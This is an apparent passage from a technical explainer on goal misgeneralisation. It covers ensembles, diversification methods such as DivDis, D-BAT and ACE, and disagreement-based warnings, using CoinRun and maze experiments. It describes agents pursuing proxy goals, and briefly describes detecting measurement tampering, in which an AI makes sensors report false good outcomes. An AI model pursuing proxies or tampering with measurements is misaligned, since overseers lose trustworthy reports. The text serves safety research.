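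As before, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many went for the green line and others for the yellow gem, even though the agents differed only in their random seed. Most still navigated the maze competently.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek argue that most of the difference between agents that seemed to have learned "go to the line" and those that seemed to have learned "go to the yellow thing" comes from which part of the image data they used. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow line shows up in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find it through either. They suggest that agents that relied on the green grid went for the green line, while those that relied on the red grid, where a pure green line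 doesn't appear, went for the gem.

To test the idea, they trained new agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two colours, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose a yellow gem over a red line, so the explanation is good but incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape after all.

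This result suggests that some variety may not be enough for an ensemble. The agents differed, but most followed one of two proxies, "bright in the red grid" or "bright in the green grid". If the designers wanted lines of any colour, neither proxy is the intended rule, and a vote between them would not recover it. The result is also a reason to be less confident that agents which behave alike have learned the same rule. The agents looked much more alike when tested with only the red line than when tested with the green line.

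Voting gives much better protection against rare faults. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line and looked for unusual ones. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, the chance that at least three of five ensemble members have the fault is about 1 in 13 million. For the same reason, a rare good rule would hardly ever win a vote. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent individually, so their experiments don't show how a group would have behaved.

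### Why every run may learn the same proxy

Networks trained by gradient descent, which reduces error in small steps, tend to learn simple features first and may never learn more complex ones. This tendency is called *simplicity bias*. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, either of which is enough to classify it perfectly. The first number is above zero for class A and below zero for class B, so a single cut separates the classes. On the second number, the classes alternate in bands, so separating them takes several cuts. A network will usually learn the single cut first.

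Once the network has learned the simple feature, training provides little pressure to learn the bands. With log loss, each example corrects the network's output in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the network already gives to the correct label. At the start, q is about 0.5. When the simple feature has raised it to 0.99, the correction is a fiftieth of its original size. This happens whatever the starting weights were, so every member of an ensemble may learn only the simple feature.

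*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested ensembles on artificial and image-based datasets built to make this bias visible. Ensembles of separately trained networks helped to some extent, but they still relied exclusively on the simplest feature. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, didn't make networks use the complex features either. The bias may be weaker in ordinary data, but these results show that p can be practically zero for a rule that fits the training data perfectly.

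In reinforcement learning, a proxy can also be easier to learn because pursuing it leads to reward more often. Langosco and colleagues built a maze in which an agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

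A shared proxy can persist even when the training data contain some evidence against it. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner, then varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Simplicity bias is compatible with variation between seeds. The red and green grids are about equally easy to use, so which one a network uses can depend on chance. "Move right" may be so much easier to learn than "find the coin" that nearly every run learns it. This would also explain why the same 100 BERT models varied so much on swapped sentences but failed together on passives, although McCoy and colleagues did not test the cause. An ensemble is least useful when the proxy is much simpler than the intended rule, which is also when a single network is most likely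 to misgeneralise.

### Acting with an ensemble

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested whether ensembles of agents act more safely than single agents. The first setting was a five-by-five grid with one goal square worth +1 and one lava square worth −1. Each agent was a *Q-network*, which estimates the total future reward for each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. A single Q-network could still walk into the lava on new layouts after training on 1,000 others.

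Kenton and colleagues trained nine Q-networks from different starting weights and averaged their estimates of each action's value. This significantly reduced the number of new layouts in which the agent ended up in lava. In one layout, one network gave its highest estimate to a step into the lava, but the average favoured a safe move.

Averaging such estimates can lead to a different action than voting. Suppose eight networks estimate 0.6 for going left and 0.5 for going right, while the ninth estimates −1 for left and 0.5 for right. Eight of the nine would vote to go left, but the average for left is only 0.42, so the averaged agent goes right. One network that predicts a large loss can therefore outweigh a majority that slightly favours the other action, which is useful if its prediction about the lava is correct. A minority that has learned the intended rule could likewise outweigh a majority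 that has misgeneralised, if its estimates differ strongly enough.

The second setting was a simplified version of CoinRun in which lava was the only danger. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels with PPO, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. They combined the agents by majority vote and by averaging the scores from which the agents compute their action probabilities. Neither way of combining them significantly reduced falls into lava or increased the share of levels completed, although there was a slight improvement with only 10 training levels.

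They suspect that the results differ because of how soon a mistake takes effect. On the grid, the fatal move is the one into the lava, so a better choice at that moment prevents the accident. In CoinRun, an agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and it can't change course in the air. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in the number of ensemble members, the training method and the complexity of the game, so they don't show which difference was responsible. The spread among the five agents' value estimates was more useful as a warning shortly before a fall.

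More importantly, neither experiment tested whether agents had learned the wrong goal. The test levels came from the same distribution as the training levels, and in CoinRun the coin was always on the right. An agent that had learned only to run right and avoid lava would have done as well as one that pursued the coin. Kenton and colleagues measured a loss of competence on unfamiliar layouts, and the members of an ensemble may well differ more in those mistakes than they would if they had all learned the same wrong goal.

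No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a plain deep ensemble of agents pursues the intended goal more often than its members do. Such a test would take little compute, since each agent in the simplified maze took less than an hour to train. The consistent failures in CoinRun suggest that p is low there, but those results come from single agents, and an ensemble that averages action probabilities could behave differently from one that votes.

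### Changing the training levels instead

Another way to deal with two rules that fit the data is to find training levels on which they differ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with *minimax regret*. An agent's regret on a level is the gap between the best achievable score and its own expected score:

regret = best possible expected score − agent's expected score

Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels, whereas minimax-regret training minimises the agent's regret on the mix where that regret is highest. Suppose an agent pursues a proxy and loses the whole reward of 1 on 1% of levels and nothing on the rest. Its average regret is 0.01, which ordinary training might leave uncorrected. An adversary that controls the mix can choose only the harmful 1% of levels, which raises the agent's regret to 1.

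Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective rules out serious goal misgeneralisation under certain conditions. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy achieves the best possible score on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has expected regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in deployment. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, and it holds only if training gets within ε of the minimum.

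In practice, the researchers approximate the adversary by storing levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and training the agent on levels drawn from that store. A more advanced version also edits stored levels to create new ones. They compared these methods with ordinary training in three small maze tasks. In the first, an agent had to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner. Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels, compared with the 2% that was enough in CoinRun. Every regret-based method they tried avoided the problem when the share was 1%, and some did when it was lower.

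The results depended heavily on how well the method could estimate regret. When the researchers calculated the best possible score exactly, by solving each maze, the most advanced version worked in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goal from the proxy. Without the exact score, the method uses the best score the agent has achieved on a level as its estimate. In a task with keys and chests, agents seldom achieved a high score on the important levels by chance, so the method underestimated their regret, and the most advanced version did worse than ordinary training.

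Minimax-regret training is meant to raise p in the voting calculation, whereas an ensemble adds voters without changing p. Minimax-regret training doesn't require the designers to know the proxy in advance, but they must be able to generate levels where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the true goal lead to different behaviour. The reward must also be correct on those levels.

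## Can networks be trained to learn different rules?

Researchers can add a penalty to the training loss that grows when the members of an ensemble behave alike, instead of relying on random starting weights to make them differ. Networks trained this way sometimes learn rules that ordinary training almost never finds. Someone must then identify which member has learned the intended rule.

### DivDis

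Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a method called DivDis. Their running example is a classifier that learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could go by the animal or by the background, and either rule gets every training photograph right. A photograph of a cow in the desert would separate the two rules. DivDis requires photographs like this, but not their labels. It works as follows:

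1. Build one network with a shared body and several output layers, called *heads*. Each head makes its own prediction, so it plays the part of an ensemble member. Lee and colleagues mostly used two.
2. Train every head to predict the labels of the training data.
3. At the same time, run the heads on unlabelled inputs from the new conditions and penalise any statistical dependence between their predictions.
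4. Ask a person to label a few of the unlabelled inputs on which the heads disagree most. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

For heads f₁, f₂ and so on, the training loss is

Σᵢ fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ dependence(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ balance(fᵢ)

Here "fit" is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled data, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The balance term compares how often a head assigns each label on the unlabelled data with the label's expected frequency. Without it, a head could reduce its dependence on the other head by labelling every new photograph a camel.

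Dependence is the mutual information between two heads' predictions across the unlabelled inputs:

dependence = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p(a,b) is the share of inputs to which one head gives label a and the other gives label b. Suppose that each head answers "cow" for half of the photographs. If the heads always agree, the dependence is 1 bit. If they agree on exactly half of the photographs, whichever label is involved, it is zero. If they always give opposite answers, it is 1 bit again. Lee and colleagues chose independence over opposition because a head that reverses every answer of another head is still using the same feature.

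"Diversify and Disambiguate" tests DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The training set included only photographs in which the bird matched the background. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for a plain ensemble of two networks. Adding the selection step to the plain ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%, presumably because neither network had learned to classify by the bird. With four labels from the new conditions, DivDis also beat two methods that trained on 128 such labels.

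DivDis had good but uneven results on less artificial data. At recognising tumours in images from an unfamiliar hospital, it reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, DivDis reached only 55.0% on the group where it was least accurate. Another method reached 81.1% on the same measure when tuned with labels that marked the groups, but 40.6% without them.

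### Opposite answers and different gradients

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after another. The first trains normally. The second must fit the same labelled data while giving different answers from the first on the unlabelled data. For two possible labels, the penalty on each unlabelled input is

−log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

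where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to label 0. The sum in brackets is the chance that the networks would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both give 0.9 to the same label, that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71 (with natural logarithms). If they give 0.9 to opposite labels, the penalty is only 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simplified case, where colour and shape both predict the label perfectly in training, the first network uses only colour, and the unlabelled data mix the two features. If the second network minimises the loss, it uses only shape. The table gives their test accuracy when the unlabelled data resembled the test data. In the top three tasks, a simple proxy predicted the training labels perfectly.

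| Task | Ordinary network | Better of two D-BAT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, with colour as the proxy | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Clothing, with a digit as the proxy | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Vehicles, with a digit as the proxy | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Tumours, unfamiliar hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Waterbirds, with some mismatched training photographs | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Household and office objects, new image style | 50.4% | 51.1% |

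The gain was largest where an ordinary network had almost completely failed. On the tumour images, averaging the two D-BAT networks gave 91.9%, slightly worse than using the better one. One would expect this if the penalty pushes one network towards a worse rule.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, had earlier tried a method that needs no unlabelled data. It compares the networks' *gradients*, which describe how an output changes when each input feature changes slightly. For two networks g₁ and g₂, the penalty at a training point h is the dot product

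∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

which is large when both outputs respond strongly to the same features. Networks that fit the same training point but have different gradients there will give increasingly different predictions as the input moves away from it.

The main test by Teney and colleagues used images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a picture from CIFAR-10. Any one block was enough to predict the label, but all 32 ordinary networks, trained from different seeds, used only the digit. When only the other blocks predicted the label, even the best of the 32 was close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the gradient penalty and 96 networks, the best member reached 84.7% on house numbers, 71.7% on clothing and 61.7% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with only one informative block reached 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7% respectively, so the penalty recovered much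 of what could be learned. The ordinary networks could have learned these rules but missed them because of simplicity bias.

The gains on ordinary photographs were much smaller. On a task of recognising activities in unfamiliar places, the best of 64 networks scored 67.1%, up from 64.9%. These figures assume someone can identify the best network, and Teney and colleagues say their paper "is not about building ensembles". In the Waterbirds test by Lee and colleagues, the gradient method scored only 33.4%. But that test used two members, and Teney and colleagues had found that larger collections worked better.

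### A test on CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied diversification to the game in which agents had learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), was a proprietary algorithm developed by Aligned AI, where the lead authors worked. The paper describes the procedure around the algorithm but not the algorithm itself.

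An agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE used these images and the rewarded ones to produce two candidate reward functions, one that matched reaching the right-hand end and one that matched getting the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues used the candidate rewards in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximised their average. For the other agent, a person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the right candidate, which takes a single bit of feedback. That agent then trained on the chosen reward for another 100,000 time steps, on levels with the coin in random places. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

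| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of two candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

An agent that always moves right gets the coin only when it is in the way, so its success rate serves as a baseline. Standard training raised the rate by 3.63 percentage points over this baseline, perhaps by teaching the agent to avoid monsters and lava, while ACE with feedback raised it by 16.20 points. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin that the standard agent had passed. This is good evidence that the ACE agent was pursuing the coin at least some of the time.

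This result is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that ACE solves goal misgeneralisation. The agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so we can't tell how many of these failures were due to a lack of skill. They also did not test another diversification method on the same task. The task also favoured the prudent agent, because an agent can usually collect the coin and then run to the end. Averaging two rewards would help less if pursuing one meant giving up the other.

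### How much disagreement is right?

The intended rule and the proxy may differ on nearly all the unlabelled inputs or on only a few. D-BAT's penalty is smallest when two networks disagree on every unlabelled input. DivDis's is smallest when their predictions are independent, which means disagreeing on half the inputs if there are two equally common labels. If the rules differ on only 10% of inputs, two DivDis heads that had learned them perfectly would still have 0.53 bits of mutual information. Training could reduce this penalty by making the heads disagree on inputs where the rules agree.

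Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed experimentally in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that accuracy depends on how often the rules conflict on the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when they always conflicted, and DivDis worked best when they conflicted on half of the data. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates of conflict. If the rules never differ on the unlabelled data, neither method can separate them.

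ACE's developers later published a loss function designed to avoid the problem, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). The user specifies a minimum share of unlabelled inputs on which the rules differ. If the minimum is 10% and there are 1,000 inputs, the basic version finds the 50 on which the heads are already closest to answering 0 and 1, and the 50 on which they are closest to answering 1 and 0. It trains the heads to disagree confidently on those 100 inputs and does not train them on the rest.

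Across six datasets, the method worked better than DivDis and D-BAT when the chosen minimum did not exceed the real share and was fairly close to it. On Waterbirds with some mismatched training photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell from 70.9% with a minimum of 50% to 53.9% with a poorly chosen minimum of 10%, little better than the 51.1% of an ordinary network. DivDis got 67.7% in this comparison, but Lee and colleagues had reported 81.0% to 85.6% for it on the same benchmark, so the details of training also matter a lot. Aligned AI partly funded the work, and the method has a patent pending.

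Training networks to disagree by the right amount does not guarantee that any of them learns a sensible rule. Suppose the correct labels for four new inputs are 1111, and the alternatives are 0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001 and 0110. Any two of these seven agree on at most half of the inputs, so they are very diverse, but none gets more than half of the labels right. Benoit and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A flexible enough network could fit the training data and still produce any of these patterns on the new inputs, so diversification depends on the network's inductive bias to favour meaningful rules.

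In their experiments, the best choice of network design and pre-training beat the second best by 10 to 20 points. With D-BAT and one set of unlabelled images, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. With the same training data but a different set of unlabelled images, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and ResNet-18 reached 77.0%. Training more than two members didn't help meaningfully. This differs from the result of Teney and colleagues, who used a different method and images with four useful features.

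The unlabelled data can also introduce a new proxy. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, a network can detect which set an image came from and change its answer accordingly. When they replaced the unlabelled cars and trucks with other subjects, such as frogs and cats, D-BAT's accuracy on vehicles fell from 73.3% to 58.0%. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to diversify networks without a separate unlabelled set.

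Anyone who can collect CoinRun levels with the coin in new places could also reward the agent on them, and adding a few such levels to training fixed most of the original problem. Diversification is therefore most useful when new inputs are easy to collect but correct labels or rewards are hard to get.

### Choosing with a little feedback

If two heads disagree about an input with two possible labels, one of them must be right, so a single correct label can show which head learned the correct rule if both follow their rules perfectly. Real heads make mistakes, so more labels may be needed. If the better head is right on 80% of the disputed inputs, one label will identify it 80% of the time and five labels will do so 94% of the time. Labelling inputs at random is less efficient, because inputs on which the heads agree don't help to choose between them. If the heads disagree on 10% of inputs,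 random labelling needs about ten times as many labels.

Labelling only the inputs on which a single network is least sure would often miss its mistakes. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) uses a toy example to show that a network that has learned a proxy can be confident where it is wrong. The network then learns little from labels for the inputs it is unsure about, because it already gets them right. Two heads that have learned different rules expose the confident mistakes if one of them has learned something close to the intended rule.

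A person can sometimes choose between heads without labelling any new inputs. Lee and colleagues used heat maps to show which part of a training image each head relied on. One relied on a digit and the other on a vehicle, so anyone who knew the task could pick the right head.

Knowing how the rules differ can also be enough. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes sensors report a good outcome that did not happen. In the trusted training data, the sensors were always right. In the new data, tampering occurred only when the real outcome was bad, so whenever the heads disagreed, the right answer was "bad". The best existing detector, which used the separate sensor readings, still outperformed ACE on both datasets tested, though ACE came within one percentage point of it on one.

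### Do the members still represent a posterior?

In general they do not. Independent draws from the posterior ignore one another, whereas these methods make each member depend on what the others have learned. If one sampled pairs of networks with such a penalty, their joint probability would be

p(w₁,w₂) ∝ p(w₁|D) p(w₂|D) exp[−λ × penalty(w₁,w₂)]

With λ = 0, this gives two independent posterior draws. With any other value, each network's own distribution will usually differ from the posterior.

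In the earlier example, the posterior probability is 90% for "head right" and 10% for "get the coin". Two independent draws will both head right 81% of the time and will include one network of each kind 18% of the time. A penalty strong enough to rule out agreement leaves only the mixed pairs. This makes the coin rule much easier to find, but half of the networks now pursue the coin, even though that rule's posterior probability is still 10%. Their disagreement shows that two rules fit the data, but not how probable each one is. It may also cause false alarms, since Daniels and colleagues note that heads can learn to disagree because of unrelated features.

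DivDis also departs from Bayes' rule by using unlabelled inputs. Adding unlabelled photographs of cows in the desert changes what DivDis learns, but it would not change the posterior as defined earlier.

Lee and colleagues defend diversity by arguing that beliefs should be spread over all the rules that fit the data. This resembles a flat prior, but a flat prior over every possible labelling would be useless because, for any new input, half of the labellings that fit the training data give one answer and half give the other. Some *repulsive ensembles* are designed to push members apart while keeping the group as a whole close to the posterior, but DivDis and D-BAT are not.

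One could still use diversification to find candidate rules and then weigh them using Bayes' theorem. Suppose the prior odds are nine to one in favour of "head right" over the coin rule, and a person labels one disputed case with a 5% chance of error. If the label supports the coin rule, the probability of that rule rises from 10% to 68%, and a second such label raises it to 98%. DivDis would pick the coin rule after one label, in effect treating the two rules as equally probable beforehand. The Bayesian calculation needs the prior odds, which a pair of networks trained to disagree cannot provide.

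## Can disagreement between networks reveal misgeneralised behaviour?

Disagreement can reveal a mistake on an input if at least one network does not make it, even when a vote or an average would not correct it. In the earlier example, each run has a 20% chance of learning the intended rule, so a majority of five networks follows that rule only about 6% of the time. But at least one of the five learns it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so disagreement would expose the mistake far more often than a majority vote would correct it.

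Disagreement can reveal misgeneralisation even when none of the networks is right. In the maze experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, some agents went to the green line and others to the yellow gem. Comparing the agents would have revealed this split even if none of them had learned to go to lines of any colour.

Responding to warnings also takes effort. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. It will flag 8 wrong actions and about 50 right ones, so roughly six in seven alarms will be false. Disagreement causes false alarms whenever more than one action would work. For example, two agents may jump at slightly different moments and both clear the lava.

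### Unusual inputs and wrong actions

Detecting an unusual input is not the same as detecting a wrong action, as these cases from earlier experiments and from CoinRun show.

| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar-looking input** | The agent collects a coin in the usual place | The agent runs past a coin in a new place |
| **Unusual input** | The agent collects the coin against a new background | The agent gets stuck when its view is upside down |

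An OOD detector compares an input with the training data, so it would flag inputs in the bottom row. OOD-detection scores, such as those reported for HMC, measure success at that task. Goal misgeneralisation often belongs in the top right cell, because the detail that separates the intended rule from the proxy can be a small part of the input, such as the few pixels that change when a coin is misplaced.

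One can instead train a classifier to recognise wrong actions directly. In their five-by-five grid with lava, Kenton and colleagues recorded whether each action during training led straight into the lava, then trained a separate network to predict this. In new layouts, the classifier blocked any action it rated too dangerous and the agent tried its next choice. The agent fell into the lava less often, but with more than 100 training layouts it also reached the goal less often than an agent without the classifier, probably because the classifier blocked some safe actions. This approach needs examples of the wrong action, which are easy to get for lava but not for a proxy that nobody has thought of.

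### Predicting a fall into lava

Disagreement needs no examples of the mistake. Kenton and colleagues tested it as a warning signal in their simplified CoinRun, with five separately trained agents. Each agent had a *value function*, which estimates the total reward still to come from the current position. They combined the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five estimates into one score,

U = αμ + βσ

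and imagined calling a person for help whenever U passed a threshold. With a negative α and a positive β, the score rises when the estimates are lower or more spread out. Suppose α is −1 and β is 1. If all five estimates are 4, U is −4. If one of them drops to −4, the mean falls to 2.4, the standard deviation rises to 3.2 and U becomes 0.8.

The researchers ran the ensemble once on each of 1,000 new levels and compared the share of falls that U predicted against the share of false alarms. For agents trained on only 10 levels, using the spread as well as the mean gave better predictions one step ahead than using the mean alone. The spread helped less for predicting falls up to ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

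The spread was therefore most useful one step before the fall, when the agent was already in mid-air and couldn't steer away from the lava. A warning at that point wouldn't help a person who had only the agent's own controls, but it might help someone who could stop the machine.

In these tests the coin was always on the right, so they concerned lost competence, and the result may not apply to agents that pursue a wrong goal. The value function that Langosco and colleagues examined gave its highest estimates just before the right-hand wall. If five agents with similar value functions ran past a coin, their estimates would probably all be high, and U would stay low.

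### Asking a mentor for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested warning signals on the original misplaced-coin problem. They put a single agent, trained with the coin at the right-hand end, in 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. At any time step the agent could ask for help, and a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, would choose that step's action.

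Five of the signals came from the probabilities the agent gave to its possible actions. They included the highest probability, the probability of the action it chose, and the entropy. The researchers set the thresholds from training levels. For example, the agent might request help whenever its highest probability was below the 20th percentile of the values seen in training.

Two other signals came from an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to map training inputs near a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. One version used the raw image, and the other used the agent's *internal features*, the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. As a baseline, the agent requested help at random.

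| Basis for requesting help | Performance at a given rate of requests |
|---|---|
| Action probabilities (five signals) | Better than no help, with no significant difference between the five |
| Anomaly score, raw image | Barely better than action probabilities |
| Anomaly score, internal features | Clearly better than action probabilities |
| Random | Significantly better than action probabilities, about equal to the anomaly scores |

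With every signal, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it seldom asked for help. But the random baseline shows that this is weak evidence that the signals detect misgeneralisation, since advice from a second agent that can find the coin is useful at almost any time. Requests triggered by action probabilities did worse than random ones because of their timing. The agent made most of them at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely made one when it met the coin. Random requests came throughout the level, including early on, when the second agent could still guide it to the coin.

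The request rates point to the same problem. A threshold set at the 20th percentile in training led to requests at very close to 20% of steps in the new levels, and the match was similar for other percentiles. If moving the coin had made the agent much less certain overall, the rate would have risen.

To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two further policies on the new levels, which would not normally be possible. At each step, these policies chose which of the two agents would act. Both did far better than every signal in the table, and even better than the second agent alone. The policy that received the raw image chose the second agent at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the first agent's internal features chose the second agent at 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with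 it absent. It had learned to do so near ledges, where the coin often was.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all, because the agent never needed to notice it to get reward. This would explain why its action probabilities didn't react. The claim may be slightly too strong, since they examined only one layer, and Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin a little less often than it would have if the coin were invisible.

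An ensemble might do better, but neither this experiment nor Kenton and colleagues' tested one in a case where agents learned the wrong goal. If one of five members had learned to get the coin, it would choose a different action as soon as the others began to run past, and this disagreement would provide the early warning that a single agent's action probabilities did not.

### Estimating an error rate without labels

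Disagreement between networks has been better at estimating how often they are wrong than at identifying individual mistakes. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks and counted how often they gave different labels to new images. The disagreement rate, which can be measured without correct labels, nearly matched the error rate. The table gives averages over 100 copies of ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

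| Difference between the runs | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Order of the data | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |

The match between disagreement rate and error rate is surprising, because two networks that are each wrong on a third of images could disagree on anywhere from none to two-thirds of them. Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated in the sense that, among all inputs to which a share q of training runs gives a certain label, that label is correct for a share q of those inputs.

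With two labels, A and B, the proof is short. Take the inputs that a share q of runs labels A. Two runs chosen at random disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q). If the ensemble is calibrated, A is correct for a share q of these inputs, and a random run gets them wrong with probability 1 − q. B is correct for the rest, and a random run gets those wrong with probability q. The total error is

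q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

which equals the disagreement. If 80% of runs answer A, both rates are 32%.

If calibration fails, the disagreement rate can differ from the error rate. Suppose 80% of runs answer A but A is correct for only 30% of these inputs. Disagreement is still 32%, but the error is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 62%. The gap between disagreement and error is at most the calibration error in the table. This limit is loose. For runs with different starting weights, the gap was 0.030 and the limit was 0.098.

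Even with perfect calibration, the result doesn't identify which answers are wrong. In the 80% case, disagreement on each input is 32% whether the correct label is A or B, but a random run is wrong 20% of the time if the label is A and 80% of the time if it is B. The disagreement and error rates match only when averaged over many inputs, which isn't enough for a person deciding whether to trust a particular action.

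Kirsch and Gal raise a more basic objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated in new conditions requires correct labels from those conditions, and anyone with those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. It also isn't safe to assume that calibration carries over. With 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Kirsch and Gal found that calibration deteriorated as disagreement increased, and that it was markedly worse on a shifted set of images. However, they also found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement, an empirical relationship that the calibration theorem doesn't fully explain.

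Jiang and colleagues' own tests under distribution shift gave mixed results. They trained networks on one of four kinds of image (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. Disagreement between pre-trained networks roughly matched their error, except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

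### Agreement-on-the-line

A later method does not require disagreement to equal error. It uses the line, from the tests of effective robustness, that relates networks' accuracy on familiar data to their accuracy on shifted data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted how often pairs of networks agreed on familiar data against how often they agreed on shifted data. These points also fell on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line.

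This makes it possible to find the accuracy line without labels from the new conditions:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on familiar, labelled data.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on familiar data and on unlabelled shifted data.
3. Fit a line to the agreement rates.
4. Use that line to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimate of its shifted accuracy.

The line is straight on a transformed scale:

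Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion to its left. For CIFAR-10 images with added fog, the agreement rates gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network with 90% accuracy on clean images has Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, so the right-hand side is about 0.88 and the estimated accuracy in fog is 81%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%.

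Baek and colleagues tested a refined version that also uses each network's agreement with the others. In the table, an R² of 1 means the agreement rates lie exactly on a line. The other columns give the average error, in percentage points, of the accuracy estimates.

| Shift | R² of agreement line | Line method | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 0.997 | 1.11 | 5.98 |
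| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 3.47 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 0.993 | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images, new times and regions | 0.995 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Tumour images, unfamiliar hospital | 0.226 | 5.47 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera locations | 0.424 | 4.95 | 7.35 |

The method did worst on the tumour and wildlife images, where the accuracy of different networks doesn't follow a line closely either. But the low R² is a sign that the estimates are unreliable, and calculating it requires no labels from the new conditions, which is an advantage over plain disagreement. The regularity is still unexplained, and the matching slopes appear only for neural networks, not for other classifiers such as random forests.

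Estimating accuracy from disagreement also requires networks whose mistakes differ enough, which separate runs from one pre-trained model may not provide. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this by training only a new final layer on top of CLIP, a pre-trained image model. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average estimation error was 14.6% of the true accuracy when the final layers started from different random weights, and 37.0% when only the order of the data differed. In the second case, the networks agreed too often on the corrupted images, which made the estimates too optimistic.

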